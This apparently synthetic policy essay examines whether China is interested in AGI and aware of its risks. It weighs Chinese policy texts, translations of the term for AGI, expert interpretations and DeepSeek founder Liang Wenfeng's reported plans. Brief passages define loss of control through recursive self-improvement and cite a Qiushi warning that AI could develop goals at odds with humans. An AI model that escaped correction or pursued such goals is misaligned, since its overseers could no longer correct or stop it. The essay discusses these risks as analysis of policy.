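# Is China's professed lack of interest in AGI, and its supposed ignorance of the risks, credible?

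## What is said to be China's position, and how can it be tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Several American companies are trying to build it, and a good deal of American policy rests on the belief that China is trying too. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, according to which the balance of power would flip if China reached AGI first. That fear later became a main reason for restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. It also appears in arguments about safety. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't.

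Many specialists on China dispute that Beijing is racing toward AGI. They say it wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) dismissed the race story as "powerful, yet misleading". Some observers also claim that China's leaders do not grasp how dangerous advanced AI could be. By September 2026, Thompson found that experts had become less certain of China's lack of interest in AGI, partly because of leaked remarks by the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies.

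### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement about China is about what AGI means. Under a loose definition, it is a system that can learn any intellectual task a person can. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a staged debate in early 2025 that used a much stricter test. It applied the slang term "AGI-pilled" only to people who think that AI will probably surpass humans in essentially every relevant field within years, not decades, and that this justifies huge investment. A government could think human-level AI possible one day and fund a laboratory to look into it without meeting that test.

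Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If this loop ran fast enough, the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A fast loop makes that more likely, since human overseers would have less time to notice a fault in one generation of systems before the next arrived.

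Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden take-off in software. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses the term more loosely. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he calls his own creation "the first AGI agent". It is a simulated child that learned to handle toys and now does household chores in a virtual town. By that usage China already has AGI, but not of a kind that should worry Washington.

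The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous, because it joins a word that can mean "general" or "general-purpose" to the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party body of about two dozen top leaders, used it in the published summary of a meeting: 要重视通用人工智能发展. This can be soundly translated as either "Attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence" or "Attach importance to developing general-purpose AI." Someone reading the first translation would see a national ambition to match the human mind, while someone reading the second would see officials catching up with ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. In the rest of the sentence, the Politburo calls for an innovation ecosystem and for guarding against risks.

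Party newspapers later explained the phrase without settling its meaning. Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the *Economic Daily* defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which can do only set tasks. Chan and the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate both take that contrast as evidence for the milder meaning. But the passage Chan translates fits their reading less well than they allow. It gives "strong AI", a common label for AI with human-like abilities, as another name for general AI, and describes a system that generalises and draws inferences as a person does.

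William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the puzzle is imaginary. In an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they trace the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Having studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, they report that authors use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what researchers mean, but weaker evidence of what officials mean, because officials took up the phrase years later, when everyone was discussing large language models. "AGI" is the safer translation where the author is a scientist or adds the English letters, but the milder sense is at least as likely in a list of industrial priorities.

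### Two claims, and who has made them

Interest in AGI and awareness of its risks are separate matters, because a government can want AGI and fear it, or care about neither. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development. Beijing is therefore not simply ignorant of the risks, but it remains unclear whether the dangers it has in mind include a machine that nobody can switch off as well as a threat to Party rule.

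The two claims are related in one respect. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that a person who expects no transformative AI has no reason to fear that it will end humanity. A Chinese warning about loss of control is therefore some evidence that its author takes AGI seriously, but little evidence of whether the author wants to build it.

The claim that Beijing fails to understand the risks comes from outsiders, since no government professes ignorance. The claim that China lacks interest in AGI is closer to what Chinese speakers have said, though less close than confident summaries imply.

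Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, gave one of the plainest statements of China's position on a World Economic Forum panel in Davos in January 2026. He was discussing the AI+ initiative, the State Council's 2025 programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. In the transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he says of the programme's text that "you cannot find any words talking about AGI". He adds that this "does not mean" the government fails to understand AGI's importance, only that it puts more emphasis on adoption. He cites its targets for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices, which is to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Gong, who is an academic and not an official, was explicitly rejecting an inference that many foreign readers draw from the programme's text.

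On the same panel, Zhang Yutong, president of the model developer Moonshot AI, gave a different reason for China's approach. She said her company knew from the first day that it did not have "the luxury to just scale up the compute", meaning the computing power used to train and run models. Her remark describes a limit on resources and is not evidence against an ambition to build AGI.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, went further than Gong. In November 2025 he met coaches and winners of an international programming contest, and one coach asked him how long AGI would take. Huawei's minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), record that he gave no date and answered that the two countries have different goals. He said the United States is exploring AGI and superintelligence, while China studies how to use AI in mines, cement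 production, schools and public health. This is about as clear a statement of disinterest as any prominent Chinese figure has made. But Ren holds no government post, and he had called himself an amateur on AI earlier in the session. The goals he attributed to China also closely resemble Huawei's business, which includes selling AI models for blast furnaces, coal mines and ports. Deng, who covered the remarks for the *South China Morning Post*, likewise tied them to Huawei's AI investments.

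The leadership itself has said less. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's sceptic cites this as proof that Beijing has no race mentality, while its believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. Neither points out that the quote does not mention AGI. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at a Politburo study session in 2025 but, as Chan notes, did not mention AGI there either.

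Neither Chan nor ChinaTalk quotes a Chinese leader saying that the country does not want AGI, though such a quotation would strengthen the case for disinterest. When Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", he was drawing an inference from programmes, priorities and omissions. It is a reasonable inference by a careful observer, but later retellings tend not to distinguish it from a Chinese statement. Official reticence also encourages the opposite claim. Geopolitechs describes how outsiders make up for the lack of information with guesses, which go as far as a secret Manhattan Project.

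### Who can speak for China

A quotation attributed to "China" may come from the top of the Party or from a professor interviewed by a newspaper. Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* ranks the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee highest, followed by the Politburo and then the Central Committee, which has several hundred members. The State Council, led by the premier, is the government's cabinet. Its ministries turn priorities into programmes, while regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decide which AI services may reach the public.

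A Chinese policy document's legal force does not always match its political weight. Laws come from the National People's Congress, regulations from the State Council, and rules from central departments and local governments; Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* classes all of these as legislative documents. Much of AI policy is issued in less binding forms. The AI+ text is a State Council "opinion", which guides officials but is not a law. A "notice", according to CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank), sets out how lower levels of government should implement instructions from the top. A Politburo summary has no legal force, but it is better evidence of the leaders' priorities than even a large number of city plans. Central documents on new industries are also often deliberately vague so that local officials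 can experiment, which means a phrase with two meanings may suit its drafters.

Party journals are harder to weigh. Trivium China (2026) describes *Qiushi* as the Party's top theory journal, and ministers publish there under their own names, as the state security minister Chen Yixin did in April 2026. On 27 November 2026 *Qiushi*'s website carried *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which warns that AI, in the course of an intelligence explosion, could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. An essay in the journal earlier that month had made the same point. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that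 some may read it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. Both points seem right, because *Qiushi* would hardly print such a warning against the leadership's wishes, but the leadership can allow an idea into print without adopting it.

State-owned newspapers are weaker evidence. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who object to a "winner-takes-all" view of AI. The article helps show what Beijing is happy for foreigners to hear, but it gives no information about budgets.

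Local governments, laboratories and companies mostly speak for themselves. A city that announces an AGI plan may be competing for investment or for the favour of higher officials. According to CSET, Zhu Songchun told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu wanted the state to believe this, but his saying so doesn't show that it did. Several company founders name AGI as their goal, but Geopolitechs warns that such remarks often reflect personal views. Zhu complains that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds.

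### Four readings of the record

Four explanations could account for this. The first is genuine disinterest, in which Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and does not much care who builds AGI first. The second is constrained interest, in which Beijing wants AGI but lacks the means, above all the chips. ChinaTalk's believer holds that Chinese companies would build the giant clusters if they had the chips. The third is concealed pursuit, in which the talk of practical uses hides a state effort to reach AGI. The fourth is a divided system, in which companies seek AGI while the state gives priority to diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. ChinaTalk ends up close to this last view, objecting that asking whether "China" is racing wrongly treats the country as a single actor.

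The table sets out what an observer should expect to find if each were true.

| Reading | Policy documents | Private speech | Spending | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine disinterest | AGI absent or mentioned in passing; targets count adoption | Matches public speech | Goes to applications, and stays there even when chips are plentiful | Cover content, fraud and jobs; little on loss of control |
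| Constrained interest | Support for advanced models, with worry about chips and data | Complaints about shortages | Heavy on chips; large training clusters follow as supply allows | Light on leading developers, to avoid widening the gap |
| Concealed pursuit | AGI absent, or hidden behind bland terms | Contradicts public speech | Unexplained flows of chips, power and researchers to closed sites | Public rules that exempt or never reach the secret work |
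| Divided system | Central texts stress diffusion; laboratories and companies name AGI | Founders keen, officials lukewarm | Private money at the frontier, state money in adoption | Controls on public release more than on research |

The documents column is the least useful for telling the readings apart, although documents are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get. An adoption plan that doesn't mention AGI fits three of the four rows and would not be very surprising in the other. Spending is more useful, but disinterest and constrained interest can look identical while chips are scarce, because a country without enough chips to fill a giant cluster goes without one whether or not it wants one. The difference shows up in spending when chips become easier to get.

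Some analysts' views don't fit a single row. CSET argues that China pursues both diffusion and state-sponsored AGI, the latter along several technical routes, and sees no contradiction between them. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* likewise describes a fusion of the two. Both draw on published Chinese material, so if they are right, China is understating its pursuit of AGI more than hiding it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus to industry's limits as well as Beijing's priorities. The correct reading may also change over time, since a state that was uninterested in AGI in 2023 may have become interested by 2026.

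### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker faces the same consequences for making it whether it is true or false. Ren's remark about national goals is an example. He would have faced no penalty for making it if a state AGI programme had been under way, and he might not have known of one. Such statements can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, but they are much weaker evidence between rivals, because a country that was racing would also want its rival to relax. Private remarks are somewhat better evidence, since the speaker does not expect foreigners to hear them, though a founder addressing investors has his own reasons to exaggerate.

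Omissions are weaker still, and some illustrative numbers show by how much. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds between disinterest and quiet pursuit. Suppose also that a policy text would leave out AGI with probability 0.9 if Beijing were uninterested, and with probability 0.6 if it were quietly pursuing AGI, because a plan about adoption has little cause to bring the subject up in either case. The analyst reads the text and finds no AGI. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disinterest is now

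(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

The omission raises the analyst's estimate from 50 per cent to 60. Someone who began at 20 per cent would reach only 27, which helps explain how a believer and a sceptic can read the same plan and both keep their opinions. Five independent omissions would raise the 50 per cent to about 88, but ministries and provinces copy central wording, so five plans drafted from one template provide little more evidence than one.

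On the same invented numbers, a mention of AGI would be stronger evidence than an omission. A text would name AGI with probability 0.1 if China were uninterested in it and 0.4 if China were pursuing it, so a single clear reference would cut the probability of disinterest from 50 per cent to 20. A reference to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a list of industrial priorities would be less clear, and therefore much weaker evidence.

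Chan looks for costly signals, which are actions that would set a party back if its words were false. He argues that if Beijing were sprinting toward AGI, it would have moved faster to let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, would be pulling company data centres into one central system, and would want the best Chinese models kept closed. As of February 2026 he saw none of these. If an act of restraint had probability 0.8 under disinterest and 0.2 under pursuit (again, invented figures), it would raise an analyst's confidence in disinterest from 50 per cent to 80, slightly further than three independent omissions would.

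It is hard to tell how much China has given up through this restraint. Beijing limits chip imports partly to protect its own chipmakers, and a government that wanted AGI in fifteen years instead of five might do the same. Publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, would be a real sacrifice for a country in the lead, but a company several months behind gives up much less and gains users.

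## What do China's policy documents say about AGI?

Much of the debate about Beijing's intentions is based on five policy texts. Analysts draw opposite conclusions from them, partly because the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* means different things in different texts, and in one case within the same text. None of them sets a deadline or a numerical target for AGI.

| Text | Issuing body | Where the term appears | What the numerical targets measure | Best translation |
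|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once, in a box of research topics | Size of the AI industry | General-purpose AI |
| Summary of a meeting on the economy, April 2023 | Politburo | One sentence | No targets | Uncertain |
| Measures on "general AI", May 2023 | Beijing city government | Title and throughout, but only one point in 21 concerns new routes to it | Size of the city's AI industry (in a companion plan) | General-purpose AI, except in that one point |
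| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | State Council | Nowhere | Adoption | None needed |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | One clause in a section on models and algorithms | Nothing on AGI | AGI |

### One phrase in 2017, one sentence in 2023

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan more than five years before ChatGPT came out. The plan set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

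In the plan's Chinese text, *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears once, at the end of the first of eight research topics in a box on basic theory. The full phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, can mean either "data-driven mathematical models and theories of AGI" or "data-driven, general-purpose mathematical models and theories of AI". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which mistranslates "mathematical" as "data" but evidently does not treat the phrase as a reference to AGI. Three topics further down the same box, the plan uses *tongyong* for computing methods in swarm intelligence, where it can only mean "general-purpose". "General-purpose" is therefore the better translation here too.

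CSET's analysts disagree, and open a study of Chinese research by claiming that the 2017 plan announced China's intent to create AGI. One ambiguous phrase can't support that claim. The better evidence is in passages that don't use the term, where the State Council asks for AI with strong powers of generalisation, and for "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. But "hybrid" in this plan means people and machines working together, so even the second passage doesn't call for a machine that matches people by itself. The rest of the study is more useful, because it gives evidence of what scientists were working on, whatever the State Council had meant. CSET's researchers reviewed Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most covered routine applications, while a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI.

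The April 2023 sentence carries more authority. Heide notes that it was the first time a published Politburo summary had promoted general AI. But it is a small part of the summary, which covers a meeting about the economy. It ends a paragraph on industry, right after charging points for electric cars, energy storage and the power grid. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), it takes up 24 of roughly a thousand words, while housing policy gets several times as many. The Politburo named no sum of money.

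Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), from the state broadcaster CGTN, uses "general artificial intelligence". If the leadership had cared how foreigners understood the phrase, its two main outlets for foreign readers would probably have used the same translation. Xinhua's choice is weak evidence for the stronger translation, since a translator may have picked the more familiar English term.

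### Cities take up the term

Beijing's city government responded in less than a month. On 23 May 2023 it issued "Several Measures" to promote innovation in *tongyong rengong zhineng*, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The contents are more ordinary than the title, which suggests an official AGI programme if the term is translated as "artificial general intelligence".

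The official English version of Beijing Municipal Government (2023) uses "AGI" throughout. Three of its 21 points cover computing power, three cover training data, five cover large models and related technology, six cover applications and four cover supervision. The applications include answering residents' requests, guiding patients to the right medical service and giving investment advice. Nobody had built AGI in May 2023, so officials planning these applications must have meant large language models and similar systems.

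In point 11, however, the city promises to work on the basic theory of AGI and to look for new routes to it through general agents, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" intelligence, meaning AI that learns and acts through a physical body such as a robot. "AGI" is the right translation in that point, and "general-purpose AI" fits most of the other twenty. CSET's translators seem to have preferred the milder term. Their *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024) gives the title of the 2023 measures as promoting "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", although Hannas and Chang, also at CSET, hold that the Chinese term and AGI are interchangeable.

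The practical help went to developers of large models. Heide reports that the city called their need for computing power "urgent" and planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre. The city also set up a data-sharing partnership with nine initial members. The numerical targets are in a companion plan for making Beijing an AI hub by 2025. The English version, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), mentions general intelligence only once, listing "general intelligent agents" as a research field in the first of 16 tasks. In its drafting note to the hub plan, the city set a target of 300 billion yuan for the core AI industry, with growth of at least 10 per cent a year. Companies selling face-recognition cameras and companies trying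 to build AGI would count equally towards that target.

Other places followed. The Jamestown Foundation lists a three-year action plan in Anhui province, a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew over 120 enterprises, and another in the Anhui city of Wuhu with more than 300 teams. Some winners at Wuhu could get large provincial subsidies if they set up their projects in Anhui, which suggests the organisers were thinking about local investment. Shanghai's notice of April 2025 looks more like a research agenda, with embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence among its subfields.

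Industry analysts inside the state also use the term loosely. In a presentation on the "*tongyong rengong zhineng* industry", CCID (2025), a research institute under China's industry ministry, measured the global market by sales of large language models. That industry already has customers and a growth rate, so it can't be an AGI industry in the sense that worries Washington. The number of Chinese plans with "AGI" in the title is therefore a poor guide to how many officials were trying to match the human mind.

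### The AI+ opinions

The State Council released its AI+ opinions on 26 August 2025. Matt Sheehan ranks them below the 2017 plan and the 2023 rules on generative AI, but above the many other AI policies of the previous eight years. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he explains that the name means "AI plus a sector". The State Council chose six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its suggestions range from AI-assisted medical diagnosis to AI that offers "spiritual comfort and companionship".

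The numerical targets are the adoption figures that Gong Ke cited at Davos, 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It isn't obvious how anyone would check these figures, which could refer to people, companies or machines. By 2035 China should also have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Sheehan thinks such targets matter mainly as a signal to officials and companies. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, likewise treats them as aspirations, and adds in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the detail comes in plans for particular sectors and provinces. The Chongqing Municipal Government's plan of July 2026, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, repeats the national target of 90 per cent by 2030 and adds a local one, a core "intelligent economy" industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

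The AI+ opinions don't mention AGI, and Sheehan finds that they pay relatively little attention to frontier models. But the State Council expects AI to "reshape the paradigm of human production and life" and to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". It attributes these changes to adoption, and evidently thinks, or at least wants officials to think, that something close to today's AI could bring them about if enough people used it. An American who believes that only AGI could change the economy so much may still see a hidden AGI programme in those phrases.

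### "Explore" in 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, covers subjects from grain to lunar exploration. A short section on models and algorithms encourages work on agents, embodied AI, swarm intelligence and models that handle images and sound as well as text. It then adds a twelve-character phrase, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Zilan Qian translates as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence covers general-purpose large models (通用大模型), which the plan aims to develop alongside models for particular industries.

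Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term is no longer ambiguous, because the drafters treat AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks. The verb "explore" supports her reading, since Chinese companies had already been selling general-purpose models for years and there was no need to explore a path to them. "General-purpose AI" was a sound translation in 2017 and a possible one in 2023, but it is hard to defend here.

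"Explore" is also a weak verb by the standards of this plan. For chips, machine tools and basic software, the plan calls for extraordinary measures and decisive breakthroughs. For AI, it calls for China to seize the commanding heights (抢占制高点) in industrial applications. It sets numerical targets for specific projects, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations. It sets none for AGI, and Qian points out that AGI isn't in the plan's executive summary. The plan promises only to study the case for building very large computing clusters, which an AGI effort on the American model would need.

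However, a box of frontier science projects lists building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". The project appears under brain science, next to research on brain diseases. The AI item in the same box covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data security, but doesn't mention AGI. The brain-inspired system looks like a research project that neuroscientists proposed, though its inclusion does show that the state is willing to endorse building general intelligence.

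Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks scientists brought the idea to the leadership from below. Her evidence is that phrases in the Five-Year Plan resemble what leading researchers were saying in 2024 and 2025. Beijing's city government also promised in its 2023 measures to "explore new paths to AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), and the national clause of 2026 is almost the same. Drafters at every level borrow from each other, so shared wording doesn't prove who influenced whom. But a phrase that appeared in a city plan three years before the national one fits Qian's account better than it fits a secret decision at the top.

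### Has AGI quietly become central?

Jamestown makes the fullest case that China has a strategy for AGI. According to Jamestown, the State Council set general intelligence as a research horizon in 2017, and the next year Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. Local governments then turned the idea into programmes, and by August 2025 the AI+ opinions had linked it to national targets. On this view, diffusion and frontier research are "two inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. If that is right, a plan for diffusion isn't evidence that China is indifferent to AGI, because diffusion is part of its AGI strategy.

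The argument is coherent, but the original Chinese supports several of its steps less strongly than Jamestown's English wording suggests. Jamestown writes that the 2017 plan defines new-generation AI to include models of general AI, but the phrase is one item in a list of research topics. It later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term 通用人工智能, which contradicts its own quotation from the plan.

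Jamestown's account of the AI+ opinions has a similar problem. It describes the "AI-native enterprises" that the State Council wants as having "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase it quotes, 智能原生企业, contains the word for "intelligence" and not "general". Its "AGI-linked targets" are the adoption targets for devices and agents. Jamestown also relies on a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials discussed general-purpose large models for manufacturing. The drafters of the Five-Year Plan later distinguished such models from AGI.

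Xi's remarks to the Politburo's study session in April 2025 give better support to Jamestown, which quotes his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI and takes it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. In the official Chinese summary, Xi says that China can't gain that advantage without breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. So he does care about the frontier, and those who describe Chinese policy as purely practical tend to leave this out. But the summary's headline includes an instruction to stress applications (突出应用导向), and he doesn't name AGI. In the introduction to its English translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), CSET reports that Xi wants China to achieve superiority in AI. He could want that without believing that AGI is close or would be decisive.

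Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in 2018 but writes that his speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". If a text supports Jamestown's thesis whether or not it mentions AGI, no document could count against that thesis.

Still, a few months after Jamestown published its 2025 analysis, AGI appeared by name in a national plan, one sentence away from a call to put models into use. That supports Jamestown's analysis, and it supports Hannas and Chang even more, since they claim only that China pursues AGI along several technical routes while also spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan, with its agents, robots, swarms and brain-inspired systems, looks much like what they describe. But the wording doesn't show that AGI is "central", because the drafters treat it as worth exploring while treating chips as an emergency.

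### Do development goals crowd it out?

The other camp starts from the topics the documents discuss most. The Wire China essay argues that China's AI strategy "prioritizes long-term developmental goals" while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Arcesati expected the two main themes of the Five-Year Plan to be diffusion and self-reliance, above all in chips. Sheehan argues that China has limited money, chips, talent and official attention for AI, and that the Party has directed its largest push to mobilise them, the AI+ initiative, at applications.

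This describes the AI+ opinions almost perfectly, and it fits most of the Five-Year Plan. Arcesati's forecast was especially accurate, since the drafters reserved their most urgent language for chips and other technologies that China wants to make for itself. But the Wire China essay, Sheehan's analysis and Arcesati's forecast all came out before March 2026. Until then, it was still possible to say that no recent central plan had clearly named AGI as something to pursue. The Brookings article mentions the new Five-Year Plan, but only for making embodied AI a target industry. It leaves out that the drafters list embodied AI and the exploration of AGI in the same sentence.

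That sentence shows why the two interpretations are hard to tell apart. Brookings treats robots as part of an alternative to the AGI race, whereas many Chinese scientists regard them as the way to reach AGI. Qian suspects that the state is mostly concerned about a shrinking workforce. A grant for humanoid robots would look the same in all three cases. Chips raise the same problem, because a country needs them both to run hospital software and to train a frontier model.

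The wording supports the claim that development goals dominate. It also supports calling AGI marginal, if that means a small share of the text, weak verbs and no targets. But the 2026 clause makes it hard to maintain, as some readers have, that Beijing has no interest in AGI. How much the clause should change an analyst's view depends on how easily such a clause gets into a plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that an uninterested government would include it with probability 0.3, perhaps to please persistent scientists, and a government seriously pursuing AGI with probability 0.6. An analyst who began at even odds would then put the chance of disinterest at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 33 per cent. That is a noticeable shift, but a bold commitment with a date and a budget would justify a larger one.

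The share of a policy document devoted to a topic is also a crude measure of the topic's priority. To spread AI through the economy, Beijing has to persuade thousands of mayors, hospital directors and factory managers to adopt it, and explaining how takes many pages. It could pay a few laboratories to work on AGI without instructing anyone else.

### What silence can and cannot show

Sheehan describes documents such as the AI+ opinions as the first half of a "call and response", in which the leadership names a technology as a priority and local officials respond because they expect better performance reviews and faster promotion. Investors, universities and parents choosing a degree for their child respond too. He watched this happen after the Internet+ campaign of 2015 and again after the 2017 AI plan. The second time, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment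 fund, a branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, and a university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the three-year action plan that the industry ministry issued in response, which included concrete metrics for progress up to 2020.

When Beijing wants the whole country to push a technology, it says so publicly, because provinces and investors can't act on a goal they haven't been told about. The AI+ opinions don't mention AGI, which is good evidence that in 2025 the leadership was not asking them to mobilise for it. For the same reason, the word "explore" in the Five-Year Plan would be stronger evidence of such a push if a ministry followed it with an action plan and metrics, as one did within about six months of the 2017 plan.

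Silence in policy documents is much weaker evidence against the existence of projects that need few people. China did not announce its 1955 decision to build an atomic bomb, and local officials did not have to act on it. Even a public project can be missing from the highest-level texts. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry, three years before the Politburo first used the term "general artificial intelligence" in a published summary. Someone who followed only the highest-level texts would have missed the institute, even though its purpose was in its name.

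Beijing can also stop naming a priority in official documents and still pursue it. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan launched in 2015, drew American complaints during the 2018 trade dispute. Premier Li Keqiang left its name out of his annual report the following March, but the government continued to support the industries it covered. After that experience, officials have an obvious motive not to advertise an AGI goal, because the United States restricts chip exports to China partly out of fear that China has one.

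Officials sometimes don't mention a technology because they haven't anticipated it. In 2017 the State Council listed eight fields of basic AI theory, including swarm intelligence and quantum computing, but didn't mention large language models. By 2023 Beijing was subsidising computing power for developers of these models.

Chinese laboratories also describe their work in whatever terms the state currently rewards. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that published research on a "self-evolving closed loop" in September 2025. Its researchers built a system that recorded how AI agents used tools in real tasks and fed the results back into training. They reported that it discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many people in Silicon Valley would recognise this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the institute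 never used that term and described the work in terms of agents and AI+ adoption targets. Qian doesn't think Chinese laboratories are deliberately hiding their ambitions, because automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But searching documents for "AGI" would still miss some of the most relevant work.

An announcement also does not guarantee much action. Sheehan doubts that AI+ will get the response that earlier campaigns did. Government revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, so local officials have less to spend. Investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from roughly $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. A province can copy the 90 per cent target into its own plan but have little money to pursue it.

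Sheehan also considers the suspicion, which he credits to Julian Gewirtz among others, that the public focus on applications is a smokescreen for a real focus on AGI. He doesn't rule this out, and he allows that an AGI programme could be receiving considerable resources, but he doubts that it is the Party's main priority. If AI+ were only a smokescreen, the leadership would be sending much of its scarce money, chips and talent to factories and hospitals just to keep it convincing.

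## Do Chinese AI companies and scientists want to build AGI?

At least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, wants to build AGI, judging by what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting in May 2026. The meeting lasted nearly four hours, and a transcript spread across Chinese social media two months later. Because Liang was speaking to investors rather than foreign readers or Party officials, his remarks are better evidence of what he wants than a press release would be.

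### What Liang told investors

*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) condenses the 34,000-character Chinese transcript for the *National Business Daily*. In it, Liang says DeepSeek works only on the "main line" (主线) of AGI, by which he means the advances that have made language models more capable. He won't have the company work on 3D or video generation, which he thinks have little to do with intelligence. DeepSeek's chatbot and the model access it sells to businesses are by-products (副产物) of the research. He claims the company at one point didn't want to keep serving its chatbot users but couldn't drive them away.

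Liang compares progress in AI to a staircase:

1. **Chain of thought**, the step for 2025. A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it solve harder problems.
2. **Agents**, the step for 2026. A model carries out tasks as well as answering questions, which widens what it can do.
3. **Continual learning.** A model goes on learning after its training ends. Liang says that once this works, general intelligence may be easy.
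4. **AI that builds its successor.** A model that learns continually could do everything people can do, including research on the next model. Liang calls this point a singularity.
5. **Robots.** AI then enters the physical world, where it can do housework and look after the old.

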